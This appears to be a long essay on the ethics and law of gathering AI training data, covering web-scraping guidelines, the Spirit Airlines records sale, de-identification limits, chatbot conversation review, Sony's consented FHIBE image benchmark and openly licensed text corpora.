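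The third condition, the balancing test, considers how private the data is, what harm could follow and what people could reasonably expect when they posted. According to the Board, users can reasonably expect scraping if a platform is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and warns them that it may happen. They cannot reasonably expect it if the platform uses robots.txt and tests that screen out bots, and says that it does not permit AI development. A developer that fails the test can try again with safeguards, such as excluding certain sources, removing names or offering an opt-out.

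Health data, like data on religion or sexual orientation, has stronger protection, and a developer who collects it deliberately needs a further legal exception. For data collected by accident, the Board draws on a 2019 court ruling that limited a search engine operator's duties to what lay within its powers. The developer would have to filter out such data before collection, delete any that it later found, test whether the model reveals it and monitor the model after release. The draft also advises developers to avoid websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data and websites that clearly object to scraping. A patients' forum would presumably belong to the first group, so the developer should not collect the post by Marta's father even if the forum has no robots.txt file.

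The comparison with search engines fails if a post gets into the training data anyway. A search engine can remove one page from its results, but the Board accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the Board for admitting such limits but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to match.

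The balancing test also gives website owners a great deal of power over their users' rights. Two people could post the same account of an illness and have different protection because one platform's terms mention scraping. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the draft also suggests that people may now know that others could use what they publish for AI. If this knowledge weakens their claim, companies could gain a right to scrape partly by having scraped so much already, even though people can expect scraping without accepting it.

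The privacy group EPIC wants the Board to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which EPIC thinks is "nearly always". It also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for general resale. The draft covers a developer who buys such a dataset, but the best opportunity to leave people's data out comes earlier, when the broker scrapes it. The draft is more permissive than EPIC would like, since it accepts that a careful developer of a text model can generally pass the balancing test. But that developer would need to filter well, which is hard to guarantee given the failures of existing filters.

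Businesses object that the guidelines are too strict. Zyte, whose customers would benefit from looser rules, criticised the guidelines in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says that excluding sensitive content and sites for vulnerable people will probably be hard in practice. Exclusion is hard for a crawler that follows every link it finds, but much easier for a developer who starts from a list of chosen sites, which may be a reason to collect data that way.

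### Opt-in or opt-out?

An opt-out system lets curators use material unless someone objects, while an opt-in system requires someone's agreement first. Lee and colleagues favour opt-in, partly because many people do not know that scraping and training happen and so cannot object. Lawenda's figures support them, since hardly any website owners switched on an opt-out available to them. But inertia would also affect an opt-in system, because many people who would happily contribute might never get round to saying so, and curators would lose their material.

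In a recent survey by Loakman and Lin, most respondents opposed training AI on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Of the 212 members of the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the 76 AI researchers and developers. To explain the difference, Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive and may benefit personally from faster development, while the public sees companies profiting from unpaid work.

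The survey, published in November 2026 from responses collected in 2025, recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey exchange site, so the percentages may not hold for the wider population. It also asked about copyright holders, not the people the data describes. The figures also don't show how much convenience people would give up to be asked for permission. Still, a majority of the people who build these systems opposed the practice that supplies most of their data, so it is hard to dismiss the public's view as ignorance of the technology.

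Restricting web crawling can harm people who have nothing to do with commercial AI. Longpre and colleagues report that more than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler to keep text from AI companies also keeps that text from those researchers, and some sites block the Internet Archive for the same reason. Scheuerman and colleagues write that banning scraping entirely could give website owners too much power, and that scraping is a tool for auditing. For example, the auditors who found passports and children's faces in CommonPool had to download the images first.

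Refusal also changes what models learn. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites excluded AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites did (60.0% compared with 9.1%, according to Lawenda). Models trained only on what remains may learn from worse sources, and those for smaller languages such as Slovak may have much less text to learn from. These effects are a reason to pay for good journalism or negotiate access to it, but they don't mean a newspaper has to provide its work for free.

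Much of the damage to research comes from signals that cannot distinguish between uses. Longpre and colleagues propose letting owners specify which uses of their pages they allow, such as only search or only non-commercial AI, instead of listing crawlers. Content Signals are a step in this direction, though they still depend on crawlers obeying them. An archive could then keep a copy of a page for historians without making it available for commercial training. The archive would have to enforce that limit itself, because anyone who can download the copy can also train on it.

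Curators can apply different rules to different kinds of material. An opt-out is defensible for a product manual or a company's press release, where the owner wanted the widest possible audience and nobody's private life is at stake, provided that curators check for objections and honour them. For health forums, family photographs and anything by or about children, the default should be opt-in, because the people concerned often do not know about the training and cannot reliably undo it. Those people would also have to give permission themselves, so the forum's owner could not give it on behalf of Marta's father.

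## Who can agree to the sale or reuse of records about other people?

People who post on a public website know that strangers may read what they write, but they do not expect that of a work email, a chatbot conversation or a brain scan. AI developers want these records too, and the organisations that hold them have begun to sell them or put them to new uses. An organisation can agree to give up its own business secrets, but it is much harder to show that it can agree on behalf of the employees, customers or patients in its files.

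### The market in workplace records

Emails, chat messages and task lists show how people get a job done, which makes them useful for training AI agents to do office work. A spokesperson for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, called such records "some of the most valuable material for training and evaluating AI", according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*.

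Some of the sellers are companies that are closing down. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, runs Asset Hub, a service where they can sell their chat archives, emails and code. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure's chief executive said it had handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. That averages only a little over $10,000 per deal. One seller was cielo24, a captioning company, whose 13 years of records included employees' jokes and emails about their frustrations, according to a Forbes article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

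Brokers also approach companies that are still in business. Mercor says it helps "leading companies" license their operational data to AI developers. WIRED found that nearly all the data companies claim that no personal information goes into AI models. Critics doubt this, according to an extract in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. These deals are usually private, so outsiders cannot check the claim. One large sale is much easier to examine because it went through a public court.

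### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. It auctioned its internal records on 14 August. Google won with a bid of $10 million, and Mercor came second with $7.5 million.

Press reports disagree about what Google bought. Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, listed frequent flyer information, while Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, reported that the deal left it out. The sale agreement filed in August supports Bomey. PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) went through its list of assets row by row. These are some of the largest or most sensitive items:

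| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts | 97.5 million customer profiles |
| 500 million records from Microsoft Teams, a chat program | 50.2 million loyalty scheme members |
| 175,658 employee records, the oldest from 1986 | 30.9 million recorded customer calls |
| 3.4 million payroll records | 15.8 million customer chat sessions |
| 148,018 employee tax forms | 2.5 million requests for disability services |

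The list also included 190 million booking records, which may explain some of the confusion. The agreement required a third party to remove personal information from everything before Google received it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Spirit Airlines data* that Google could choose this third party, would pay for the work and had a right to comment on it. Constantin calls these terms standard for a commercial contract but unlike those of an independent audit.

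Spirit's lawyers filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. on the Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected, and the court postponed its hearing. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the union argued that the privacy terms were written to protect customers, although a disproportionate share of the data was about employees. It asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data. The union's president, Sara Nelson, said Spirit still owed flight attendants for unused holiday and sick leave. "We did not and do not consent," she said in a statement published by CWA (2026), the union's parent organisation.

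The privacy group EPIC also objected, arguing in an October brief that the agreement did not clearly protect employees, and 121 members of Congress raised concerns. A privacy ombudsman found that the companies had taken "consequential steps" to protect customers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. The ombudsman's job was to look after consumers, so this finding did not address the union's complaint.

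The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted stricter terms. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sale would now exclude employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, would check the remaining data once personal details had been removed. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Google would also have to keep the data confidential in a secure environment and not try to identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November.

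The union won major concessions, but the emails and chat messages stayed in the sale. It had lawyers who could respond over a weekend. Most American workers do not belong to a union, and the staff of a failed startup may not hear about a sale until it is over.

### Does owning the records settle the matter?

The simplest defence of the sale is that the records belonged to Spirit. Its staff wrote the emails on company accounts during paid hours. Selling what it owns is also how a bankrupt company pays its creditors, who may include its own unpaid workers.

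This is a good defence for much of what Google bought. The sale included about 30 million lines of software code, along with maintenance logs, fuel records and billions of observations of competitors' fares. Selling these exposes few people, although the code's history shows who wrote each change.

Owning a record gives a company the right to keep, copy or sell the file, but the company still has duties to the people described in it. If a clinic goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the furniture, but they may not sell patients' notes to whoever wants them, even though the clinic owns the paper the notes are written on. An employer that asks for a medical certificate before approving sick leave takes on a similar duty of confidence, whether or not a statute requires it.

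Spirit seems to have accepted this for its passengers. It owned the 97.5 million customer profiles as much as it owned the payroll files, but it kept the profiles out of the sale. However, the August agreement still let it sell a separate list of customer data, including how much each traveller spent per year, to hotel and travel companies.

The difference in treatment is probably due more to the law than to ethics. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap wrote that the sale exposed gaps in the privacy rules of US bankruptcy law, particularly for employee information, according to Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*. Judge Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection law. That law gives workers little protection, so the sale could still wrong them even if he is right.

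Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at EPIC, also argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that such sales encourage other employers to collect as much data about their staff as possible, in case they can sell it later. This incentive is weak for a small company, given what SimpleClosure's customers earned. It could be much stronger for a large employer that can license its records every year while still in business.

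### Did staff agree when they took the job?

Many employers tell new staff that work accounts belong to the company and that managers may read them. An employer could argue that anyone who accepted these terms also accepted a later sale.

The terms limit the privacy that employees can expect from their managers. Someone who insults a customer by email can hardly object when her manager reads it. But managers read messages to run the airline, while a software company wants them to train a model. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, permission for the first purpose does not extend to the second.

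Accepting a job also does not meet the usual standards of informed consent, because nobody who joined Spirit in 1986 could have known about language models. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji add that most American workers can lose their jobs for any reason or none, so they are in a poor position to refuse what an employer asks.

Employers could write AI training into future contracts. This would give people the information they lacked, but an applicant who needs the job would still sign. The clause also could not bind the other people employees write about, such as a sick parent, a divorcing spouse or a difficult customer, because they did not sign the contract.

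A union can bargain for better terms than an employee could get alone, as the flight attendants' union did, but it does not represent people who left decades ago or the relatives whom its members mention. Money would not resolve this either, because if Spirit had divided the whole $10 million among the 175,658 people in its employee records, each would have received about $57.

### Why messages without names can still identify people

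Google answered these objections by saying that it did not want personal information and would not receive any. The sale agreement relied on de-identification, which means removing or changing details so that nobody can link a record to a particular person. The agreement also required this to be done "while preserving referential integrity across the data set", which means that records that belong together have to stay linked.

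Suppose Marta schedules cabin crews for an airline with 8,000 employees. Before selling its messages, the airline replaces her name with "Employee 4471" throughout and deletes phone numbers and addresses. Her messages still show what she does, where she works and why she once swapped a shift. With invented but plausible numbers, these details narrow the search as follows:

| What the messages reveal | Employees who still fit |
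|---|---|
| She works for the airline | 8,000 |
| She schedules cabin crews | 160 |
| She is based in Detroit | 20 |
| She swapped a shift for her father's seventieth birthday | 1 |

A colleague might recognise her at once. A stranger could find the Detroit schedulers on a professional networking site and then look for the birthday, which appears in the captioned photograph Marta posted online. Because the records are linked, the stranger could then read everything else Employee 4471 wrote, including her complaints about a manager, her plans to join a union and her fear that she has inherited her father's disease. This would also expose the illness of her father, who never worked for the airline.

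A larger workforce would not protect her much. If each detail about her fits one person in ten and the details are independent, six together would fit only one person in a million. Among 80,000 account holders, there would be about a 92% chance that those six fit nobody else. Real details overlap, so a stranger might need more than six to identify her, but several years of messages contain many.

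The airline could give Marta a different code in every message, so that a stranger who recognised one message would learn nothing from the others. But then nobody could follow a task from the first request to the final reply, and the data would be much less useful for training an AI agent.

Google objects to sharing search data with rivals on the grounds that the data is almost impossible to anonymise, according to Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land. When the European Commission required Google to share such data, its first proposal removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries. The proposal illustrates how much useful detail anonymisation can remove. It is weak evidence that so much has to be removed, because Google had a commercial reason to give rivals as little as possible.

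Whether data counts as anonymous also depends on the standard used. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board adopted a three-part test in July 2026. Data fails if someone could isolate one person's records, link them with other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. Marta's messages would fail all three parts. The agreement between Spirit and Google instead required the data to meet California's standard and, for health data, a US federal one.

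A defender of the sale could reply that Google has no reason to look for Marta. It wants to teach a model to schedule crews, and it has promised not to identify anyone. Together with the secure environment and the independent assessor, this promise makes deliberate misuse much less likely. The risk grows if Google shares the data, and the August agreement let it do so with other companies that made the same promise, without having to disclose who they were. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji objected that workers could not enforce the promise because they were not parties to the contract. That objection came before the union's settlement, but neither Smalley nor Shepardson mentions a right of enforcement among the terms the union won.

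### Chatbot conversations

People often tell chatbots things they would never put in a work email. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what a user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Some of this work benefits users directly, for example by making the chatbot flatter them less.

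The contractors do not see usernames, but some conversations come with a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may mention where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI warns on its website that the model can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" and makes more mistakes in short passages. Marta's message about her father's birthday could easily have both problems. OpenAI also tells contractors to report personal information they come across. Cox saw real conversations but quoted none, to protect his sources, so readers cannot judge how often private details get through.

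Most developers rely on a default setting instead of asking users for permission. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six AI developers' policies and found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some offered no way to do so. In 2025, Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users opt out. It keeps the chats of users who allow training for up to five years, according to Project Liberty's *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used*. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

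A chatbot company has less excuse than Spirit for not asking, because the people concerned use its product. It could ask them plainly whether its staff and contractors may read their conversations. A request to help "improve the model" is less clear, because many people would probably take it to mean that only software will process what they write. One person who works with the conversations told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing them, and some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

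AI companies tend to exempt business accounts from training by default, while individuals have to find the opt-out in a settings menu. Even a user who agrees to training can consent only for herself. If Marta asks a chatbot about her father's symptoms, her permission does not cover him, so the developer should still remove what information it can about other people.

### Pooled brain and health recordings

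Medical researchers normally ask participants for consent, but later users who pool data from several studies can go beyond what the participants agreed to. Hanley and colleagues describe how developers do this with recordings of brain activity to train foundation models, general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks.

Two documents usually limit what others may do with a study's data. The consent form records what participants agreed to, and a data-use agreement is a contract between the institution that holds the data and the recipient. Under US health privacy rules, for example, a hospital can share records that contain dates and postal codes for research if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. Participants are generally not parties to data-use agreements and may never see them.

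The two documents can conflict. Imagine that a company wants to sell a tool for detecting early Alzheimer's disease and finds three suitable collections of brain recordings:

| Collection | What participants agreed to | What the data-use agreement permits |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy study, 1998 | Research on epilepsy | Any research, including commercial |
| Sleep study, 2012 | Any health research | Non-commercial research only |
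| Memory study, 2021 | Research on dementia | One approved project, then deletion |

The company could not use any of the three collections without first getting new permission or clearer terms. The hospital that ran the epilepsy study is willing to share its recordings, but it cannot pass on permission that the participants never gave. The sleep study's participants gave broad consent, but the hospital has ruled out commercial use, so the company would need new terms. The memory study looks the most promising, but an agreement written for ordinary research may not make clear whether the company must delete only the recordings or also the model it trained on them.

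This strictness can block work that could help many people, such as a tool that detects Alzheimer's early. Some of the epilepsy patients might be pleased to contribute, but many will have moved or died since 1998. In the United States, a research ethics board can waive consent for some new uses when the risk is minimal and the researchers could not practicably do the work without a waiver. That is fairer than leaving the decision to the hospital or the company, since both may benefit from the deal. However, a board's waiver does not release the company from a contract with another hospital.

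Removing names from brain recordings does not fully protect privacy either, because brain activity can be distinctive enough for someone to match two recordings of the same person. Compliance with an agreement also needs to be checked, as the UK Biobank breach showed.

### What a buyer should ask a seller to prove

Spirit guaranteed only that it owned the records and had the authority to sell them, and even this guarantee ended when the sale closed. Google agreed to take everything "as is". A responsible buyer would ask for evidence on several other points:

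1. **Permission.** The seller should produce the notices, contracts and consent forms that applied when it collected the records, along with any data-use agreements. If none of them covers AI training, it should show that it has since asked the people concerned or obtained an independent review.
2. **Contents.** It should know what kinds of information the records contain and who appears in them, including customers and relatives. The categories that the flight attendants' union had removed are a sensible minimum to exclude.
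3. **Notice.** Current and former staff should have had weeks, not a weekend, to object, and a simple way to do it.
4. **Testing.** Someone whom neither the buyer nor the seller controls should have tried to identify people in the cleaned records.
5. **Enforcement.** The limits should bind every later recipient, and the people in the records should be able to enforce them.

A buyer should be careful not to conclude too much from a test that identifies no one. Suppose testers take 1,000 random messages and cannot identify who wrote any of them. They can be 95% confident that the share of messages whose writers can be identified is below about 0.3%. In a collection of 500 million messages, that could still be up to 1.5 million. The testers would also need to examine all of a person's linked messages together, since Marta's job, city and family news might each appear in a different one.

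Few sellers could provide all this evidence today. A bankrupt company may not have the money to trace everyone who has left since 1986. A buyer can then take the code and maintenance logs without the messages. A company still in business can ask its staff for consent, as long as they lose nothing by refusing.

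## What does it take to build a dataset with permission?

A curator can avoid many of these disputes by asking people for permission before collecting their data. One of the most thorough attempts is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, which Sony AI released in November 2025. Developers can use it to test whether software that analyses pictures of people works better for some groups than others. Most developers of language models who want permission have taken a cheaper route, using text whose owners already allow anyone to reuse it.

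### How Sony asked for consent

Sony hired data vendors to recruit adults online and pay them for photographs of themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe how they tried to follow the principles that Andrews and colleagues recommended two years earlier.

According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), vendors had to tell people the project's aim and the range of pay before they joined. They also had to warn them that anyone could obtain the pictures and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. The consent form covered biometric data and its transfer to countries with weaker privacy laws. All of this was in English, so recruits first took a short language test, with questions such as choosing a synonym for "significant". Vendors could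 not pay participants to recruit their friends or help anyone through the sign-up, since a helper might rush them past the form.

Everyone pictured had to sign, and so did the copyright owner. If Marta's father had wanted to submit his birthday photograph, he would have signed as the data subject and Marta as the photographer. Her son could not have taken part because Sony accepted only adults. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says children's pictures would have made the benchmark more useful but raised complicated questions of privacy and rights.

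Sony's team used an image generator to replace bystanders, number plates and documents with plausible background in about 10% of the images, then checked every image by hand. The team tested models on four tasks before and after the changes and found no significant difference in performance.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to handle requests within 30 days, replace the withdrawn picture with a similar one where possible, and tell all registered users to delete the old version. Participants agreed that withdrawal could not undo software or publications others had already made from their data. Sony will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

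The terms of use forbid training on FHIBE, except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. One reason is that a model trained on the pictures would score misleadingly well when tested on them. The ban is also meant to stop developers from using the labels to build software that guesses people's race or gender, and to keep participants' faces out of image generators. Informed consent is much easier to obtain for such a narrow purpose than for a general-purpose model. However, users get access as soon as they register and accept the terms, so the ban relies on them to keep their word.

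Sony also excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including Illinois. Hutiri and Hoag do not give a reason, but China and Illinois both have strict rules on biometric consent. If those rules were the reason, laws meant to protect people from careless curators also deterred Sony from collecting data there even with permission.

### From 28,703 images to 10,318

The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony published little more than a third of them:

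| Reason for removal | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality or not what Sony had specified | 6,868 | 21,835 |
| Faulty consent or copyright forms | 5,855 | 15,980 |
| Labelling errors, offensive content and other small problems | about 40 | about 15,940 |
| Suspicion that the sender was not the person pictured | 3,848 | about 12,090 |
| Other removals | about 1,770 | 10,318 |

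Xiang and colleagues do not break down the last row. Random trimming probably explains much of it, because Hutiri and Hoag say the team discarded images from groups that had more than the benchmark needed.

The faulty forms made up a fifth of everything the vendors delivered, even though Sony had vetted these vendors, run a trial with them and told them exactly which signatures to collect. A company that buys "consented" data without reading the forms could easily end up with thousands of pictures that nobody had properly agreed to share.

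### Why fair pay may attract fraud

When curators pay for photographs, someone can scrape a stranger's photographs, sign the consent form as that stranger and collect the payment. The dataset then includes a person who never agreed to be in it, along with a false record of their consent. Scraped datasets avoid this kind of fraud because their curators don't pay for photographs or ask for consent.

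Sony's team first used a Google search tool to look for copies of the pictures online. If they found one of a person's pictures online, they removed all of that person's pictures, for a total of 321 images of 70 people. But 62% of the tool's matches were false, often because two pictures showed the same landmark, so reviewers also checked by hand for contradictions, such as a landmark in the background that did not fit the place the participant had named. Together, these checks removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people.

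That left 2,017 people. The team searched more thoroughly for a random 400 of them, found pictures of 14 online and removed those people too. At that rate of 3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, about 57 of the 1,617 people outside the sample would also have had pictures online. Some of them may have been honest participants who had posted their own photographs. The search could also have missed a thief who copied pictures from a private social media account.

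Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay made fraud more attractive. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, so someone in a poor country could earn more by claiming to live in a rich one. Vendors also paid extra for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave people a reason to submit pictures of someone else from those groups. The removed images fit this explanation because they more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. But the team could not establish why anyone had cheated.

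The team wanted natural, varied pictures, so it let participants send photographs they had taken years earlier. This made cheating easier, because the team had no simple way to tell these photographs from stolen ones. Photographing everyone in person would solve much of this problem, but the pictures would be more alike and people far from a studio could not take part. Checking identity documents would mean collecting more sensitive data from everyone to catch a few cheaters.

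Paying less would be a poor remedy, because honest participants would lose money too. A single worldwide rate would remove the reason to lie about where one lives, but a rate high enough to be fair in Switzerland could be very hard to refuse in Kenya. This worry already applies to FHIBE, where the median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum wage and 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. Some participants may have accepted the risk of a deepfake because they needed the money. Sony at least told them about that risk and let them keep their pay if they changed their minds.

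### The price of an image

Sony paid the vendors about $308,500, or $10.75 for each image they delivered. It discarded most of those images, so the vendor payments came to about $30 per published image. Quality checks, legal work and a platform for the data added about $450,000 in fixed costs, for a total of about $758,500, or $74 per published image.

Even this leaves out the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who each spent at least part of their time on the project during its two to three years. If together they had put in ten years of work at $150,000 a year, staff time would have cost about twice as much as everything else.

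Pictures without people are much cheaper. GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 photographs for testing whether software recognises objects from different parts of the world, cost $1.08 per image, again not counting researchers' time.

CommonPool has 12.8 billion images. Collecting that many would cost about $13.8 billion at GeoDE's price per image, or about $137.6 billion at FHIBE's price of $10.75. If curators also had to discard images at Sony's rate, they would need to collect about 35.6 billion to keep 12.8 billion, which would cost roughly $383 billion at FHIBE's price.

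These figures give only a rough idea of the cost, for several reasons:

- Fixed costs would not grow in proportion. A consent form costs about the same to draft for a thousand people as for a million, which is why it would be misleading to multiply the $74.
- FHIBE's images come with unusually detailed labels, including outlines of clothing and body parts. An image generator mostly needs a caption.
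- Many of CommonPool's pictures show no people, and its curators discard most of the collection before training.
- Prices might rise with scale. FHIBE has about five pictures of each person, so at that rate 12.8 billion images would require about 2.5 billion willing participants, roughly a third of humanity.

The last problem suggests that money is not the only limit, since no plausible budget would get a third of humanity to read and sign a consent form. A curator who wants permission from everyone pictured has to use far fewer pictures of people.

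### What the pictures lost and what they revealed

Asking for consent made the pictures less varied. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different images would be as varied as the dataset. FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with 86.2 for COCO, 93.5 for FACET and 151.2 for MIAP, which all contain images of people collected without their consent. Two earlier datasets whose subjects had consented scored 28.7 and 41.9.

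Much of the loss was in the backgrounds. When the researchers masked the people and compared only the backgrounds, FHIBE scored 31.2 and FACET 62.7. When they masked the backgrounds instead, FHIBE scored slightly higher than FACET. In pictures taken for a project, people tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame, while scraped pictures show people half hidden in a crowd.

FHIBE's tidier pictures make an easier test. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that DETR, a model that finds people in images, scored 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men on COCO, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On FHIBE, DETR scored 0.95 for people who use "she" and 0.97 for people who use "he". A developer who tested only on FHIBE might overestimate how well the model would work on a busy street.

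FHIBE was nevertheless better at showing where models treat groups differently, and why. ArcFace, a face verification model, decides whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers set it to wrongly match only one in a thousand pairs of different people. On a dataset of actors' pictures scraped from the web, it recognised 66% of true matches for women and for men alike. On FHIBE, it recognised 87% of true matches for people who use "she" and 98% for people who use "he". The team traced this gap to hairstyles, which varied more among the people who use "she". A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

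The labels also helped to explain why person detectors did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET. For one detector, the team traced the difference to how much of the body was visible. Among pictures that showed most of the body, skin tone made no significant difference. Without such labels, developers using different datasets could have reached opposite conclusions about whether a detector was biased against dark or light skin.

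Sony's team also tested two older general-purpose models. CLIP was more likely to link people of African or Asian ancestry with rural settings. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes replied "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked about a person's job. When asked what crime someone had committed, which nothing in the pictures could show, it gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin.

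FHIBE has gaps. Only 4.4% of its images come from Europe, older people are scarce, and the typical combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone has nine images. Developers cannot use it to test how well a system works for children. But the project cost less than a million dollars, excluding staff time. A large company can easily afford that, so scale is a weak excuse for testing products on pictures taken without consent.

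### Text that anyone may reuse

Language models need far more material than a benchmark does, and nobody has paid millions of writers individually. Some curators instead collect only text that is out of copyright or carries an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They counted a licence as open only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which rules out licences that forbid commercial use. EleutherAI, the research group that helped to lead the project, says in its announcement of the same name that the work took two years.

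Much of that time presumably went on checking licences, because the label on a text is often wrong. People repost copyrighted work under open licences they have no right to grant, a practice Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. A web page may also carry a Creative Commons notice that covers only one photograph on it. For web text, the team therefore checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. Some well-known web datasets have an open licence that covers the collection but not the pages in it.

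To test how the restriction affects performance, the team trained small models of the same design on several datasets, using 28 billion tokens (words and word fragments) for each. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, did better in most tests, but the Common Pile model was best on science and academic knowledge. The Common Pile model was clearly weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because its training data, like Sony's pictures, covers less of ordinary life, since few hobby blogs, tutorials and sports pages have open licences.

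The team then trained two larger models, called Comma. The first was trained on a trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama model, in more than half of the tests. The second was trained on two trillion and was competitive with Llama 2. The team lacked enough good text for two trillion tokens, so it repeated some sources up to 16 times, and it expects such repetition to bring diminishing returns. Both Llama models date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than the second Comma model in most tests.

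Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Common Corpus*, a collection of about two trillion tokens in many languages, and trained two small models on it that performed about as well as others of their size. Kandpal and colleagues object that the collection does not keep full licence information for every document and draws on a source known for licensing errors. Openly licensed text is much scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), the largest such collection in German when it was released, had 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, less than half a percent of the amount used to train Qwen3 8B.

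On a smaller scale, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares two versions of a model that received extra training on research articles. One version used all 2,657 articles and the other used only the 1,431 with permissive licences. The version trained only on permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. Some of this small loss may come from having about half as many articles.

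### Honouring refusals after the fact

Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, relies on a weaker form of permission. Its developers use web pages unless the owner has objected, but they apply objections retroactively. They collected websites' robots.txt files in January 2025, and if a site blocked AI crawlers at that time, they deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025). This answers one of the complaints about CommonPool, whose URLs still lead users to sites that now refuse crawlers.

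Respecting the refusals removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. This was a small loss, and it left enough text to train models on 15 trillion tokens. But the team treated a missing file as permission, even for sites that had gone offline and could no longer object. Since hardly any owners switch on an opt-out themselves, much of the remaining text comes from people who never made a choice. The rule also misses sites that began to refuse after January 2025, unless the developers check again before each new round of training.

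The newest version, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), came out in October. Its developers trained the smaller of two models on about four trillion more tokens and the larger on about two trillion, and taught both to understand images and sound. They again honoured opt-outs retroactively and excluded material with restrictive licences. Among models whose developers publish their data and code as well as the finished model, the smaller one leads its class on knowledge and following instructions. It also follows instructions better than the rival models whose developers keep their data secret. Specialised models are still better at recognising what is in a picture and at transcribing English speech.

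### The people in openly licensed text

The owner of a text can release it under an open licence, usually without the agreement of the people it describes. The Common Pile includes millions of pages of American court decisions, which are in the public domain. If Marta's father had sued an employer who dismissed him because of his illness, the judgment could describe his symptoms, salary and marriage. He could not have stopped its publication, and open licensing would not have required anyone to consult him.

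Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. This would not remove the name or illness of a man described in a court judgment, and deleting every name would damage history books and scientific papers. Courts have good reason to publish their decisions, since people need to see how judges use their power, but that does not require training a chatbot on the details of his marriage. A curator could leave out family, medical and employment cases, or replace the names in them, and still keep most of what a model can learn about law from the judgments.

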